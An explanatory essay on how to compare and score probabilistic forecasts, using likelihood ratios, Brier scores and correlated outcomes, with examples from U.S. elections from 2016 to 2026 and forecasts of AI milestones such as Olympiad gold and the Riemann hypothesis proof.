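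The difference between two forecasts' log scores is the natural logarithm of their likelihood ratio. FiveThirtyEight's log score for 2016 was −1.25 and HuffPost's was −3.91, a difference of 2.66, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 14.3. Their Brier scores, 0.51 and 0.96, make the gap look much smaller, because a Brier score can't exceed 1, however confident the mistake.

### The 2026 midterms

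Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, taking the Senate on election night (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026). Two days later, Morris (2026) graded the final forecasts in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. G. Elliott Morris ran FiveThirtyEight in its last years and now runs FiftyPlusOne, one of the sites in the comparison. Silver Bulletin is Nate Silver's newsletter. The last column of the table below shows how far the House result favoured FiftyPlusOne over each rival.

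| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House | Brier score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 1.02 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 1.04 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 1.04 |
| The Economist | 93% | 0.005 | 1.05 |
| Split Ticket | 92% | 0.006 | 1.07 |
| *Rule based on past midterms* | *90%* | *0.010* | *1.09* |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 | 1.10 |
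| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | 1.17 |

The worst Brier score in the table is more than eighty times the best, but the largest likelihood ratio is only 1.17, so someone who had no preference between FiftyPlusOne and Decision Desk HQ before the vote should have had almost no preference afterward.

The row in italics is a baseline that needs no polls. Fisher (2026) wrote on election day, in *US midterms 2026*, that since 1954 Democrats had won the House in every midterm under a Republican president except 2002. Counting 1954, that is nine wins out of ten. The baseline is crude, because most of those elections fell in a long period when Democrats won the House whoever was president, but it would still have scored better than two of the eight forecasters.

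The Senate was less certain, so its result separated the forecasters a little more. Silver Bulletin gave Democrats an 82% chance of winning it, FiftyPlusOne 79% and The Economist about 50%. The Democratic win favoured Silver Bulletin over The Economist by about 1.6 to 1, and over FiftyPlusOne by 1.04 to 1.

Morris's headline put FiftyPlusOne first for the House and second for the Senate. A Brier ranking on one event always puts first whoever was most confident in the side that won, because the score for an event that happens is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave it, and lower scores are better. A Democratic partisan who had said 100% for both chambers would have earned two perfect scores and beaten every forecaster in the comparison. Morris writes that "Democrats won both chambers, so the higher number was the better one", and concedes that small differences in modelling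 could have put any of the outlets on top.

The log score and the likelihood ratio also favour the most confident forecaster on the winning side, so changing the score doesn't solve this problem. The size of the ratio does show how little the ranking means. FiftyPlusOne's House score is about a fifth of Silver Bulletin's, where lower is better, but the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is 1.02.

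Scoring the forecasts daily doesn't add outcomes. According to Morris, FiftyPlusOne's forecast for control of Congress beat Kalshi's in both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August to the election. But all those comparisons depended on just one outcome per chamber. FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a better chance than the market did throughout, and Democrats won, so its forecast necessarily scored better every day. Morris also compared forecasts race by race, which brings in many more outcomes.

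The post, which describes the Brier score as a test of calibration, is wrong that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% to many events will average 0.21.

### Olympiad gold by 2025

The same arithmetic works for AI milestones. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including experts in the subjects of the questions and superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier short-range forecasting tournaments. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave gold-level performance by 2025 a 2.3% chance and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

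The result favoured the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. That is much stronger evidence than either chamber provided in 2026, though far weaker than the 2016 evidence against HuffPost. But a likelihood ratio compares only two forecasts, so it doesn't show that the experts forecast well. A forecast of 50% would have beaten theirs by 5.8 to 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had disagreed about nearly the same question. In November 2021 Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, put the chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, put it at 8%. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* proposed in advance how much credit each should get, measured in bits. One bit doubles a person's weight relative to the other. Yudkowsky would receive one bit if AI won gold, because 16 is twice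 8. Christiano would receive an eighth of a bit if it didn't, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

Suppose Yudkowsky and Christiano each have $1,000 of play money and bet in proportion to their beliefs at a price of 12%, halfway between their forecasts. The likelihood ratio is then the ratio of their money after the bet. If AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with $1,333 and Christiano with $667, a ratio of 2 to 1. If it doesn't, Christiano ends up with $1,045 and Yudkowsky with $955, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.

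Christiano also wrote that if Yudkowsky wanted more than a factor of two for being right, he should publish a number above 16% beforehand, so that Christiano would gain more if AI failed. A forecaster who says "16% or more" and later asks for the credit due to a 40% forecast has not taken the risk that goes with 40%. Commenters disagreed over whether the July 2025 result met the exact terms, but under those terms Yudkowsky could claim at most a factor of two.

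### Why rare events give lopsided evidence

Yudkowsky stood to gain a factor of 2 if he was right, and Christiano a factor of 1.1 if he was. Such lopsided stakes are normal for unlikely events. If the event happens, the ratio compares the two small probabilities the forecasters gave it, and one can easily be many times the other. If it doesn't happen, the ratio compares two probabilities close to 1, so the ratio is also close to 1.

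| Forecasts compared | Ratio if the event happens (favours the higher forecast) | Ratio if it doesn't (favours the lower forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster within a year: 30% and 1% | 30 | 1.41 |
| Trump wins in 2016: 28.6% and 2% | 14.3 | 1.37 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025: 8.6% and 2.3% | 3.7 | 1.07 |
| Democratic Senate in 2026: 82% and 50% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Democratic House in 2026: 98% and 84% | 1.2 | 8 |

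The top row is a made-up case in which forecaster A gives a 1% chance each year that AI causes a disaster of some defined kind, and forecaster B gives 30%. If a disaster happens this year, the evidence favours B by 30 to 1. If none happens, it favours A by 0.99 to 0.70, or 1.41 to 1. These ratios multiply, so the evidence favours A by 2 to 1 after two quiet years and by about 32 to 1 after ten. A disaster in the eleventh year would almost cancel the evidence from those ten quiet years.

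This calculation assumes the years are independent. B might think the danger begins only when companies build a certain kind of system, in which case we learn very little from the years before that. B would then have to give a low probability for those years, and 30% only for the later ones. A forecaster who says 30% every year and explains after ten quiet years that the danger had not begun is changing the forecast after the fact.

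Quiet years test a claim of 30% a year reasonably well, but they are nearly useless for telling small probabilities apart. If A gives 0.1% a year and B gives 1%, one disaster favours B by 10 to 1, while it takes about 250 quiet years to favour A by as much. If the disaster would leave nobody alive to score the forecasts, only quiet years can be recorded, so the record will increasingly favour A whoever is right.

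### How prior trust enters

A likelihood ratio shows how far a result should move you, so where you end up also depends on where you started:

trust in A relative to B afterwards = trust in A relative to B beforehand × likelihood ratio

If you had trusted HuffPost twice as much as FiveThirtyEight in 2016, the 14.3 to 1 result would have left you trusting FiveThirtyEight about seven times as much as HuffPost. If you had trusted The Economist twice as much as Silver Bulletin in 2026, the Senate result would still have left you trusting The Economist about 1.25 times as much as Silver Bulletin.

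*Ranking the election forecasters*, posted on a University of Richmond physics blog on the morning of the 2016 election, predicted this difficulty. It discusses a proposal by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg that modellers publish a probability for every possible combination of state results. Whoever gave the highest probability to the combination that occurred would be the best forecaster. The post endorses the idea but says it would probably settle little. If one model gave the actual map 0.8% and another gave it 0.0000005%, the first would clearly be better. If they gave it 0.8% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 1.6, about the same as in the 2026 Senate comparison, and readers would mostly keep the opinions they started with. The post adds that no better method would help in that case, because the data don't contain the answer.

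Sensible people can also disagree about the Olympiad result because they trusted the two groups differently beforehand. Superforecasters earned their title through accuracy on hundreds of earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. Someone who had trusted them four times as much as the experts would still lean very slightly towards them after a 3.7 to 1 result for the experts. Someone who thought that a record in politics says little about AI would have trusted both groups about equally, and should now clearly prefer the experts' view of AI progress.

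A result can be weaker evidence about two people's general views than about their specific forecasts. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much and suggested a factor of about 1.05, partly because neither forecaster had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the doubling into a footnote. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps, and their Olympiad forecasts depended only loosely on that. Christiano had raised his estimate considerably after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, because an easy set of problems might let a machine win gold. If he had raised it further, to 12%, the ratio would have been 1.3 with his general view of AI unchanged. The ratio of 2 is correct for the two stated numbers, but it is the most that anyone should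 apply to the two views.

The formula also works in reverse, as a check on whether people have overreacted to a result. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes an observation that the betting-market probability of someone settling another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Going from 5% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 19. If the Riemann proof alone caused the move, traders were treating the proof as 19 times as likely if P versus NP is settled before 2028 as if it isn't. That ratio is hard to believe, since an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still be years from solving P versus NP. Mowshowitz also calls the move an overreaction, though he thinks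 the earlier 5% was too low.

### Why one event can discredit only extreme forecasts

No rival can give an outcome more than 100%. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the result can therefore count against them by at most 1/p to 1, whoever they are compared with:

| Probability given to what happened | Largest possible ratio against the forecaster |
|---|---|
| 84% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 |
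| 28.6% | 3.5 |
| 2.3% | 43 |
| 2% | 50 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 |

The House result could hardly have hurt Decision Desk HQ, even against someone who was certain of a Democratic win. FiftyPlusOne took a larger risk. If Republicans had held the House, the result would have favoured Decision Desk HQ over FiftyPlusOne by 16% to 2%, or 8 to 1. According to Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), Morris wrote on election morning that Democrats had a 99-in-100 chance, because House polls had never missed by enough to save the Republicans. Forecasting 99% instead of 98% would have doubled the ratio against him to 16 to 1 after a Republican win, but it hardly matters after the Democratic win.

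Small probabilities for AI milestones carry the same risk. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude, shortly before the Riemann proof became public, estimated a 0.05% chance of such a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Once the proof arrived, a forecast of 0.5%, the top of the range Claude considered reasonable, would have beaten Claude's by 10 to 1, and a forecast of 5% would have beaten it by 100 to 1. Asked afterwards what went wrong, Claude said its largest error was not treating the question itself as a clue. People are more likely to ask about a proof within 40 days if they have heard that one may exist.

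People shared this exchange because the forecast had failed so badly, so even this example needs care. A forecaster who gives 0.05% to each of thousands of unrelated events should expect a few of them to happen, and readers who see only those failures will think the forecaster is incompetent. The 100 to 1 ratio is fair against a rival who gave this proof 5%. But if that rival also gave 5% to a hundred other breakthroughs that never came, the rival scored worse on each of those.

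A single result can count much less against a moderate forecast than against an extreme one. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet against the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu on whether AI would be able, by 2030, to write a paper unaided that was good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt promised three times as much. Litt conceded in August 2026. He had not yet seen such a paper but expected one very soon. At those odds Litt would break even if the chance was 25%, so the bet shows only that he thought it was lower than that. If he believed 24%, the result could favor another forecast over his by at most about 4 to 1. At the time he called the event "quite unlikely", which could also mean 5%, and then the limit would be 20 to 1. A bet shows which side of a number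 each person is on, so it supports a weaker comparison than two stated probabilities would.

An extreme forecast can also look wrong when it isn't. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* records that Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. He relied on the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year waiting rule, which prevents the institute from recognising OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 before 2028, though many people would now count that proof against him. For 2030, when the rule matters less, he gave 40%, while the panel's typical superforecaster gave 20.5% and its typical expert 20.4%. A "yes" in 2030 would favour Mayland over either group by about 2 to 1, but no result could separate the two groups.

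### When "we said it could happen" is a good defence

After an upset, forecasters often point out that they never ruled it out. Anyone who gave the winner more than 0% can say this, so it isn't enough of a defence by itself. Its strength depends on the probability the forecaster published. In 2016, HuffPost gave Trump a 2% chance and FiveThirtyEight gave him 28.6%. FiveThirtyEight also expected Clinton to win, but it gave the actual result 14 times the probability HuffPost did. Even a forecaster who was certain Trump would win would have given the result only 3.5 times the probability FiveThirtyEight did.

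Silver's defence of the 2016 forecast is stronger than "we said it could happen" because it compares the forecast with the consensus. He told Nevins in 2024 that the consensus gave Trump a 15% chance or less. At 15%, a ticket paying a dollar if Trump won would have cost 15 cents, but it was worth almost 29 cents on FiveThirtyEight's forecast. Trump's win favoured FiveThirtyEight over the consensus by at least 1.9 to 1, which is modest evidence for a forecaster whom many people blamed.

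The 2024 forecasts were close to even, and Trump won all seven swing states. Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby complained that forecasters had given up, and that the race was supposed to be "razor thin" whatever happened. Andrew Gelman, who has worked on The Economist's election model, replied in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) by quoting what forecasters had written before the vote. Silver had warned that a normal polling error of about 3 points could give one candidate all seven swing states. Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, had calculated that if the polls missed as they had in 2020, Trump would win all seven and 312 electoral votes, as he did. The defence is sound here because the forecasters had described the outcome in advance and treated it as quite likely.

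The defence only answers the charge that the 50-50 forecasters were wrong. It doesn't show that they were the best forecasters available. Gelman mentions Harry Crane, who made Trump about a 2-to-1 favourite and so gave the actual result about 1.3 times the probability they did. The defence doesn't show skill either, since someone who knew nothing about the race could also have said 50% and been defended in the same way.

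The defence is weakest for very low forecasts of AI milestones. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold can fairly say that events with that probability happen about once in 43 times. To make that convincing, they would have to show that nearly all the other events they put at around 2% did not happen.

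## Counting independent outcomes

A forecaster who defends one bad result by pointing to a long record needs that record to contain many independent outcomes. A presidential election produces a result in every state, but forecasters' errors in different states are correlated. A short formula gives the equivalent number of independent results, which is much smaller than fifty.

### Shared surprises

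Most polling errors in 2026 favoured the Republicans. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) compares the results with polling averages from the last three weeks. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. The average miss was about 3 points in Senate, House and governor's races alike. Morris blames pollsters' models of who will vote, and thinks the worst were those that relied most on people's past voting. A pollster who uses a faulty turnout model will make the same mistake in every state.

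Democrats also won all six Senate races that the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates how competitive races are, had called toss-ups (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*). If the six races had been independent coin flips, the same party would have won all of them only about 3% of the time. When races share errors, a sweep is quite ordinary. Someone who gave Democrats a 55% chance in each race would have been right six times, largely for one reason.

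### The effective number of outcomes

Grimmer and colleagues use a simple model to show how little the extra states add. They score each state 1 if the forecaster called it correctly and 0 if not. They assume that every state's score has the same variance σ², and that the scores of any two states in the same election have correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho). A mistake in one state gives no information about the others if ρ is 0, and the forecaster gets every state right or every state wrong if ρ is 1.

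The forecaster's measured accuracy in one election is the average of the N scores. The variance of their sum is N variances plus N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(1 − ρ)/N + σ²ρ

Over T elections whose errors are unrelated, the variance is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks the part with N in it. The other part, σ²ρ/T, shrinks only when there are more elections.

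An average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance for one election gives the number of independent outcomes that N correlated ones are worth:

effective number of outcomes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Results in one election | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit (1/ρ) | 20 | 5 | 2 |

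The United States has a little over 3,000 counties, so the third row shows roughly what a forecaster would gain by predicting every county instead of every state. The real gain would be smaller, because forecast errors are more correlated between neighbouring counties than between states, which raises ρ.

Suppose a forecaster calls 90% of fifty states correctly. If the states were independent, the standard error of that percentage would be about 4 points. With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between states, it is about 14 points, so a forecaster whose true accuracy is 76% could easily have produced the same record.

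The formula is optimistic in some ways. Grimmer and colleagues point out that forecasters are not equally accurate everywhere, since some states, such as Wyoming, are easy to call. The formula also assumes that errors in different elections are unrelated, which is doubtful. According to Morris, 2026 was the first year since 2012 in which polls underestimated Democrats overall. If pollsters repeat a mistake for a decade, the elections in that decade provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

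### A test of the 2020 state forecasts

In *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023), Arnold Barnett and a co-author tested FiveThirtyEight's final forecasts for 2020, allowing for correlation. FiveThirtyEight forecast 56 contests: the fifty states, Washington DC, and five congressional districts in Maine and Nebraska that award their own electoral votes. Its probabilities implied that the less favoured candidate would win about 5.2 of them, and the less favoured candidate won three (Florida, North Carolina and one district in Maine). In the nine states most likely to decide the election, the probabilities implied 1.8 wins for Trump, and he won two.

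The vote-share forecasts did worse. For each state and Washington DC, the researchers calculated the percentile of FiveThirtyEight's forecast range where Trump's actual share fell. These percentiles should average about 50 if the forecasts are sound, but they averaged 69.5. Trump did better than forecast in 47 of the 51 places, by 1.9 points on average. If the places were independent, the average percentile would be almost five standard deviations too high, which would practically never happen by chance.

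To allow for correlation, they looked at how often each pair of states had chosen the same presidential candidate from 1976 to 2016. This gave a standard deviation of 3.66 for the number of states Trump would win, about double the 1.79 that independence implies. They assumed that the standard deviation of the average percentile doubled too. The gap was then 2.4 standard deviations, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time, so they still concluded that the vote-share forecasts were off.

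Doubling the standard deviation makes the variance four times as large, so this adjustment treats the 51 places as about 13 independent outcomes and implies a ρ of about 0.06. That ρ is probably too low, because it should reflect how correlated forecasters' errors are between states, and voting history measures only how politically similar the states are. Massachusetts and Wyoming usually choose different presidents, but Trump beat his forecast in both. At ρ = 0.2, the same gap would be only about 1.4 standard deviations and would occur by chance about 15% of the time. A better estimate of ρ could come from the thousands of complete election maps that FiveThirtyEight simulated, which Grimmer and colleagues used in their study.

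The right ρ also depends on the score. If the whole country swings towards Trump, his vote share beats the forecast everywhere, so the vote-share errors are strongly correlated. His chance of winning also rises in every state, but that makes the forecaster's call more likely to be wrong where he had a 25% chance and more likely to be right where he had a 75% chance. These effects partly cancel out, so errors in calling the winner can be less correlated than errors in vote share.

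### Good state forecasts and poor national ones

A forecaster can do better than a rival on the states and worse on the presidency. In 2000, a forecaster who called every state correctly except Florida would have named Al Gore as the next president. One who correctly gave Florida to George W. Bush but wrongly gave him Iowa, New Mexico, Oregon and Wisconsin would have made four times as many mistakes and named the right winner. An average Brier score across states hides this because it is dominated by the safe states, which make up about four fifths of the total.

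Two forecasters can publish identical state probabilities and still disagree about who will win the election. Suppose a candidate must win Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and both forecasters give each state a 20% chance. One treats the states as independent and gives the candidate a 0.8% chance of winning all three. The other thinks the states always move together and gives the candidate 20%. Their state Brier scores will be the same whatever happens, but if the candidate wins, the second forecaster will have given the national result 25 times the probability that the first did. Trump won the presidency in 2016 by carrying these three states, which FiveThirtyEight had treated as correlated.

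The 2026 rankings also depended on whether forecasts were scored on individual races or on control of Congress. *The New York Times* scored individual races and found that betting markets did no better than the forecasting models for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, when the polls had become stale (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, accepts that markets beat his own site on individual races in the final days, but says his site beat them on control of both chambers. Most readers care most about control of Congress, but it has only two outcomes to score, and both went the same way.

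### Scoring the same forecast every day

FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on control of Congress on all 95 days. It also beat Polymarket on all 95 days for the Senate and on 93 for the House. But each chamber had only one outcome, so counting the days as separate tests would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Morris reports that from late May to election day, FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats an average 57% chance of winning the Senate and Kalshi gave them 51%. The Democratic win favours FiftyPlusOne's forecast by 57 to 51, or about 1.12 to 1. Someone who counted 95 days at those odds as 95 separate outcomes would raise that ratio to the 95th power and wrongly conclude that the evidence favoured FiftyPlusOne by about 39,000 to 1.

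FiftyPlusOne's forecasts of individual Senate races beat Kalshi's on 94 of the 95 days. But Democrats beat their polls almost everywhere, so any forecaster who leaned slightly more towards them in every race would have scored better in most races at once.

Daily scores are still useful because they reward a forecaster for being right early. A scorer can keep that benefit by averaging the daily scores within each question, as the IARPA tournament did.

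### Forecasters who rely on the same polls

Eight forecasters gave Democrats an 84% to 98% chance of winning the House in 2026, but their forecasts are not fully independent. Rakich explains that most election sites combine polls by the same outside firms instead of conducting their own. Split Ticket is a partial exception because it uses detailed data from its own national surveys, but Verasight, the company that runs those surveys, also polls for Morris.

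Betting markets are not fully independent either. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) cites research by the political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien, who found that market prices add nothing to election predictions once the polls are known. In the same post, Morris says pollsters set the baseline for forecasters' accuracy and bias in the polls is hard or impossible to overcome.

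In 2020, RealClearPolitics took a plain average of recent polls, while FiveThirtyEight weighted its polls and corrected them for past bias. In 14 close contests, both underestimated Trump's vote share by similar amounts.

The effective-number formula also applies to forecasters, with ρ as the correlation between their errors. If that correlation were 0.8, eight forecasters would count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Their agreement shows that they read the polls in much the same way, but it is weak evidence that the polls are right.

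AI forecasters can have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a language model may have seen human forecasts of a question in its training data or search results. A model that agrees with Metaculus may have copied its forecast.

### AI questions and the pace of progress

Benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and the dates of milestones all depend partly on how fast AI improves, so their outcomes are correlated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of twenty AI events in 2027, and eighteen happen. If the events were independent, we would expect fourteen, with a standard deviation of about 2, so eighteen would suggest that the forecaster was too cautious. If each pair of events has a correlation of ρ = 0.4, the standard deviation is about 6, and eighteen is unremarkable. The twenty questions then count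 as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.4), or about 2.3, independent outcomes. A thousand such questions would count as only about 2.5.

Adding more questions can also give the wrong forecaster the better score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden fair coin that sets the bias of many other coins. The others land heads two thirds of the time if the hidden coin lands heads, and one third of the time if it lands tails. A calibrated forecaster, who can't see the hidden coin, gives each of the others a 50% chance of heads. A gambler gives each a two-thirds chance. The gambler's average log score is about −0.64 if the hidden coin lands heads and −0.87 if it lands tails, while the calibrated forecaster's is about −0.69 either way.

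The gambler therefore wins about half the time, however many coins there are. After 100 flips in a heads world, multiplying the likelihood ratios for each flip typically favours the gambler by nearly 300 to 1, although the gambler has made only one guess, about which world it is. The calibrated forecaster would do much better by giving a probability for the whole sequence: a 50% chance that heads come up two thirds of the time and a 50% chance that they come up one third of the time. No sequence could then favour the gambler by more than 2 to 1.

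In a contest on AI questions, the general pace of progress is like the hidden coin. Someone who is sure progress will be fast, and answers every question accordingly, has a good chance of coming first in a fast year. One year's ranking may show little more than who guessed the pace correctly.

### Estimating ρ for AI questions

The figure of 0.4 is an assumption, and anyone scoring AI forecasts has to estimate the real one. Benchmark data give a rough idea of how closely AI abilities move together. *Benchmark correlations*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the figure is still 0.68 when the two test different kinds of skill, such as mathematics and coding. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component accounts for 79% of the variation in models' scores.

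These figures probably overstate ρ for forecasts. Newer models beat older ones on nearly every test, so comparing models released years apart raises the correlations, as Epoch AI notes. Forecasters already expect newer models to be better, and the ρ that matters for scoring is the correlation between forecast errors.

The evidence from actual forecasts is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people. Their median forecasts were too low for revenue and a cybersecurity benchmark, too high for a coding benchmark and public concern about AI, and nearly exact for two other benchmarks. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. If the pace of progress alone determined these outcomes, those errors should have been in the same direction.

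To estimate ρ from yes-or-no forecasts, convert each error to a standard scale:

z = (y − p) / √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the average of z₁ × z₂ over pairs of questions from the same year estimates ρ. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in several areas. The median forecasts for three of them were 60% (cybersecurity), 30% (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and 65% (AI acting on its own). OpenAI raised all three ratings, and the average product is 0.99.

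Taken literally, this means the three questions counted as only one independent outcome, but three questions in one year are far too few to establish that. The method also needs several years of data to distinguish a shared surprise from a habit of forecasting too low, because only the habit would persist from year to year.

Forecasters can supply an estimate of the correlation sooner if they say how one event would change their forecast of another. Suppose someone gives each of two milestones a 50% chance, and would raise the second to 70% on learning that the first had happened. The chance of both is then 0.35, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. Dividing the difference of 0.10 by the variance of each outcome, 0.25, gives ρ = 0.4. This is the forecaster's belief about the correlation, and it could be wrong.

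### Scoring in groups

It is safest to group outcomes that share a common cause. For elections, the natural group is everything decided in the same year. For AI, it might be all the capability questions from one year, with questions about regulation or public opinion in a separate group.

To compare two forecasters, a scorer can then resample whole groups of questions. Suppose A and B each answer ten questions a year for four years. A's average Brier score is better than B's by 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 in three of the years and worse by 0.07 in the other, so A leads by 0.02 overall. The scorer repeatedly draws four years at random, allowing repeats, and averages A's lead over each draw. B leads whenever the bad year is drawn at least twice, which happens in 26% of draws. Resampling the forty questions one at a time would hide much of this uncertainty, because nearly every draw would contain about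 ten questions from the bad year. Four years still give only a rough estimate of the uncertainty, and this method can't estimate it from a single year.

Paleka and colleagues point out that settling questions in different periods is not enough to make groups of forecasts independent if the forecasts were all made on the same date. Forecasts made in early 2024 about politics in 2025 and in 2026 all depended on who would win the presidency that November. Similarly, a forecaster who makes AI predictions for 2027, 2028 and 2029 on one day bases them all on the same view of the pace of progress. Collecting new forecasts each year is better, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* does this as a follow-up to the 2025 survey.

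Question writers can also choose events with different causes. Even benchmarks don't all measure the same skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one general component that accounts for about half the variation in scores, and a weaker second one that separates models good at computer tasks, especially Anthropic's Claude models, from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The essay suggests the general component may reflect companies paying to improve every skill at once. If so, a fall in investment could slow progress on all the benchmarks together, and mixing coding and mathematics questions would do little to make the outcomes independent.

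A published score should come with the effective number of outcomes and the ρ used to calculate it. When ρ is uncertain, a range for the effective number shows that uncertainty better than a single figure. For example, twenty AI questions are equivalent to about 4.2 independent outcomes at ρ = 0.2, 2.3 at 0.4 and 1.4 at 0.7.

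## Testing calibration and counting the years it takes

Anyone with a list of forecasts and outcomes can test a forecaster's calibration, but the test needs many independent outcomes, and presidential elections produce them slowly.

### Building a calibration table

The scorer first sorts the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, called bins, then compares each bin's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. If n independent events each have probability p, that share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) and falls within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The table below shows the results for 200 invented election forecasts.

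| Bin | Forecasts | Average forecast | Events that happened | Share that happened | Range to expect if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 60 | 8% | 3 | 5% | 1–15% |
| 20–40% | 20 | 30% | 8 | 40% | 10–50% |
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 55% | 28–72% |
| 60–80% | 20 | 70% | 12 | 60% | 50–90% |
| 80–100% | 80 | 94% | 78 | 98% | 89–99% |

Forecasters usually draw this as a chart, with the average forecast along the bottom, the share of events that happened up the side, and the expected range as an error bar. A perfectly calibrated record lies on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's long shots win more often than forecast and their favourites less often, so their points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

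The second and fourth bins show a hint of overconfidence, but every share is inside its range, so this table gives no good evidence of miscalibration. It also gives little evidence of calibration, because 12 out of 20 in the 60–80% bin would have been just as unsurprising if each event had had a 50% chance. Narrowing that bin's range to five points either side of 70% would take about 340 events.

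These ranges assume independent events. If the 20 races in the fourth bin came from one election and their errors had a correlation of 0.2, they would count as about four independent outcomes, and the range would run from 25% to 100%. Counting both sides of a race also overstates the number of independent events, because a 70% forecast for one candidate is already a 30% forecast for the opponent, and entering both adds no information.

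Bins can also hide errors. Suppose a forecaster makes equal numbers of 62% and 78% forecasts. If the 62% forecasts come true 78% of the time and the 78% forecasts come true 62% of the time, a single 60–80% bin will show perfect calibration.

### FiveThirtyEight's published record

Nate Silver published FiveThirtyEight's calibration record in 2019 in an article called *When We Say 70 Percent, It Really Means 70 Percent*. The site had given about a 70% chance to 5,589 events, and 71% of them happened. It had given about a 5% chance to 55,853 events, and 4% of those happened.

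If the events were independent, the standard error for the 70% group would be 0.6 points, so the match is very good. The one-point gap in the 5% group is many standard errors wide, but rounding may explain it. Silver rounded forecasts to the nearest 5%, so that group includes everything from 2.5% to 7.5%, and its average forecast could easily have been 4%.

The totals combine politics with sports. A decade of American elections has only a few thousand separate contests, so most of these events must have been games or repeated forecasts of the same contest. Three presidential elections took place between the site's launch in 2008 and the article. If FiveThirtyEight had been badly overconfident about presidential elections but well calibrated about basketball, the pooled figures would have looked much the same. The record is good evidence that Silver's team knew how to turn data into probabilities,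 but very weak evidence about whether Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 was really 71%.

### How long a skilled forecaster needs

Grimmer and colleagues calculated how many presidential elections it would take to recognise a good forecaster. Their first comparison is between a forecaster and a pundit who picks winners by flipping a coin. They made assumptions that favour a quick answer: the forecaster's chance of naming the winner never changes, the pundit's guesses are unrelated to the forecaster's, and elections are independent of one another. They then found how many elections it takes for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of having named more winners than the pundit.

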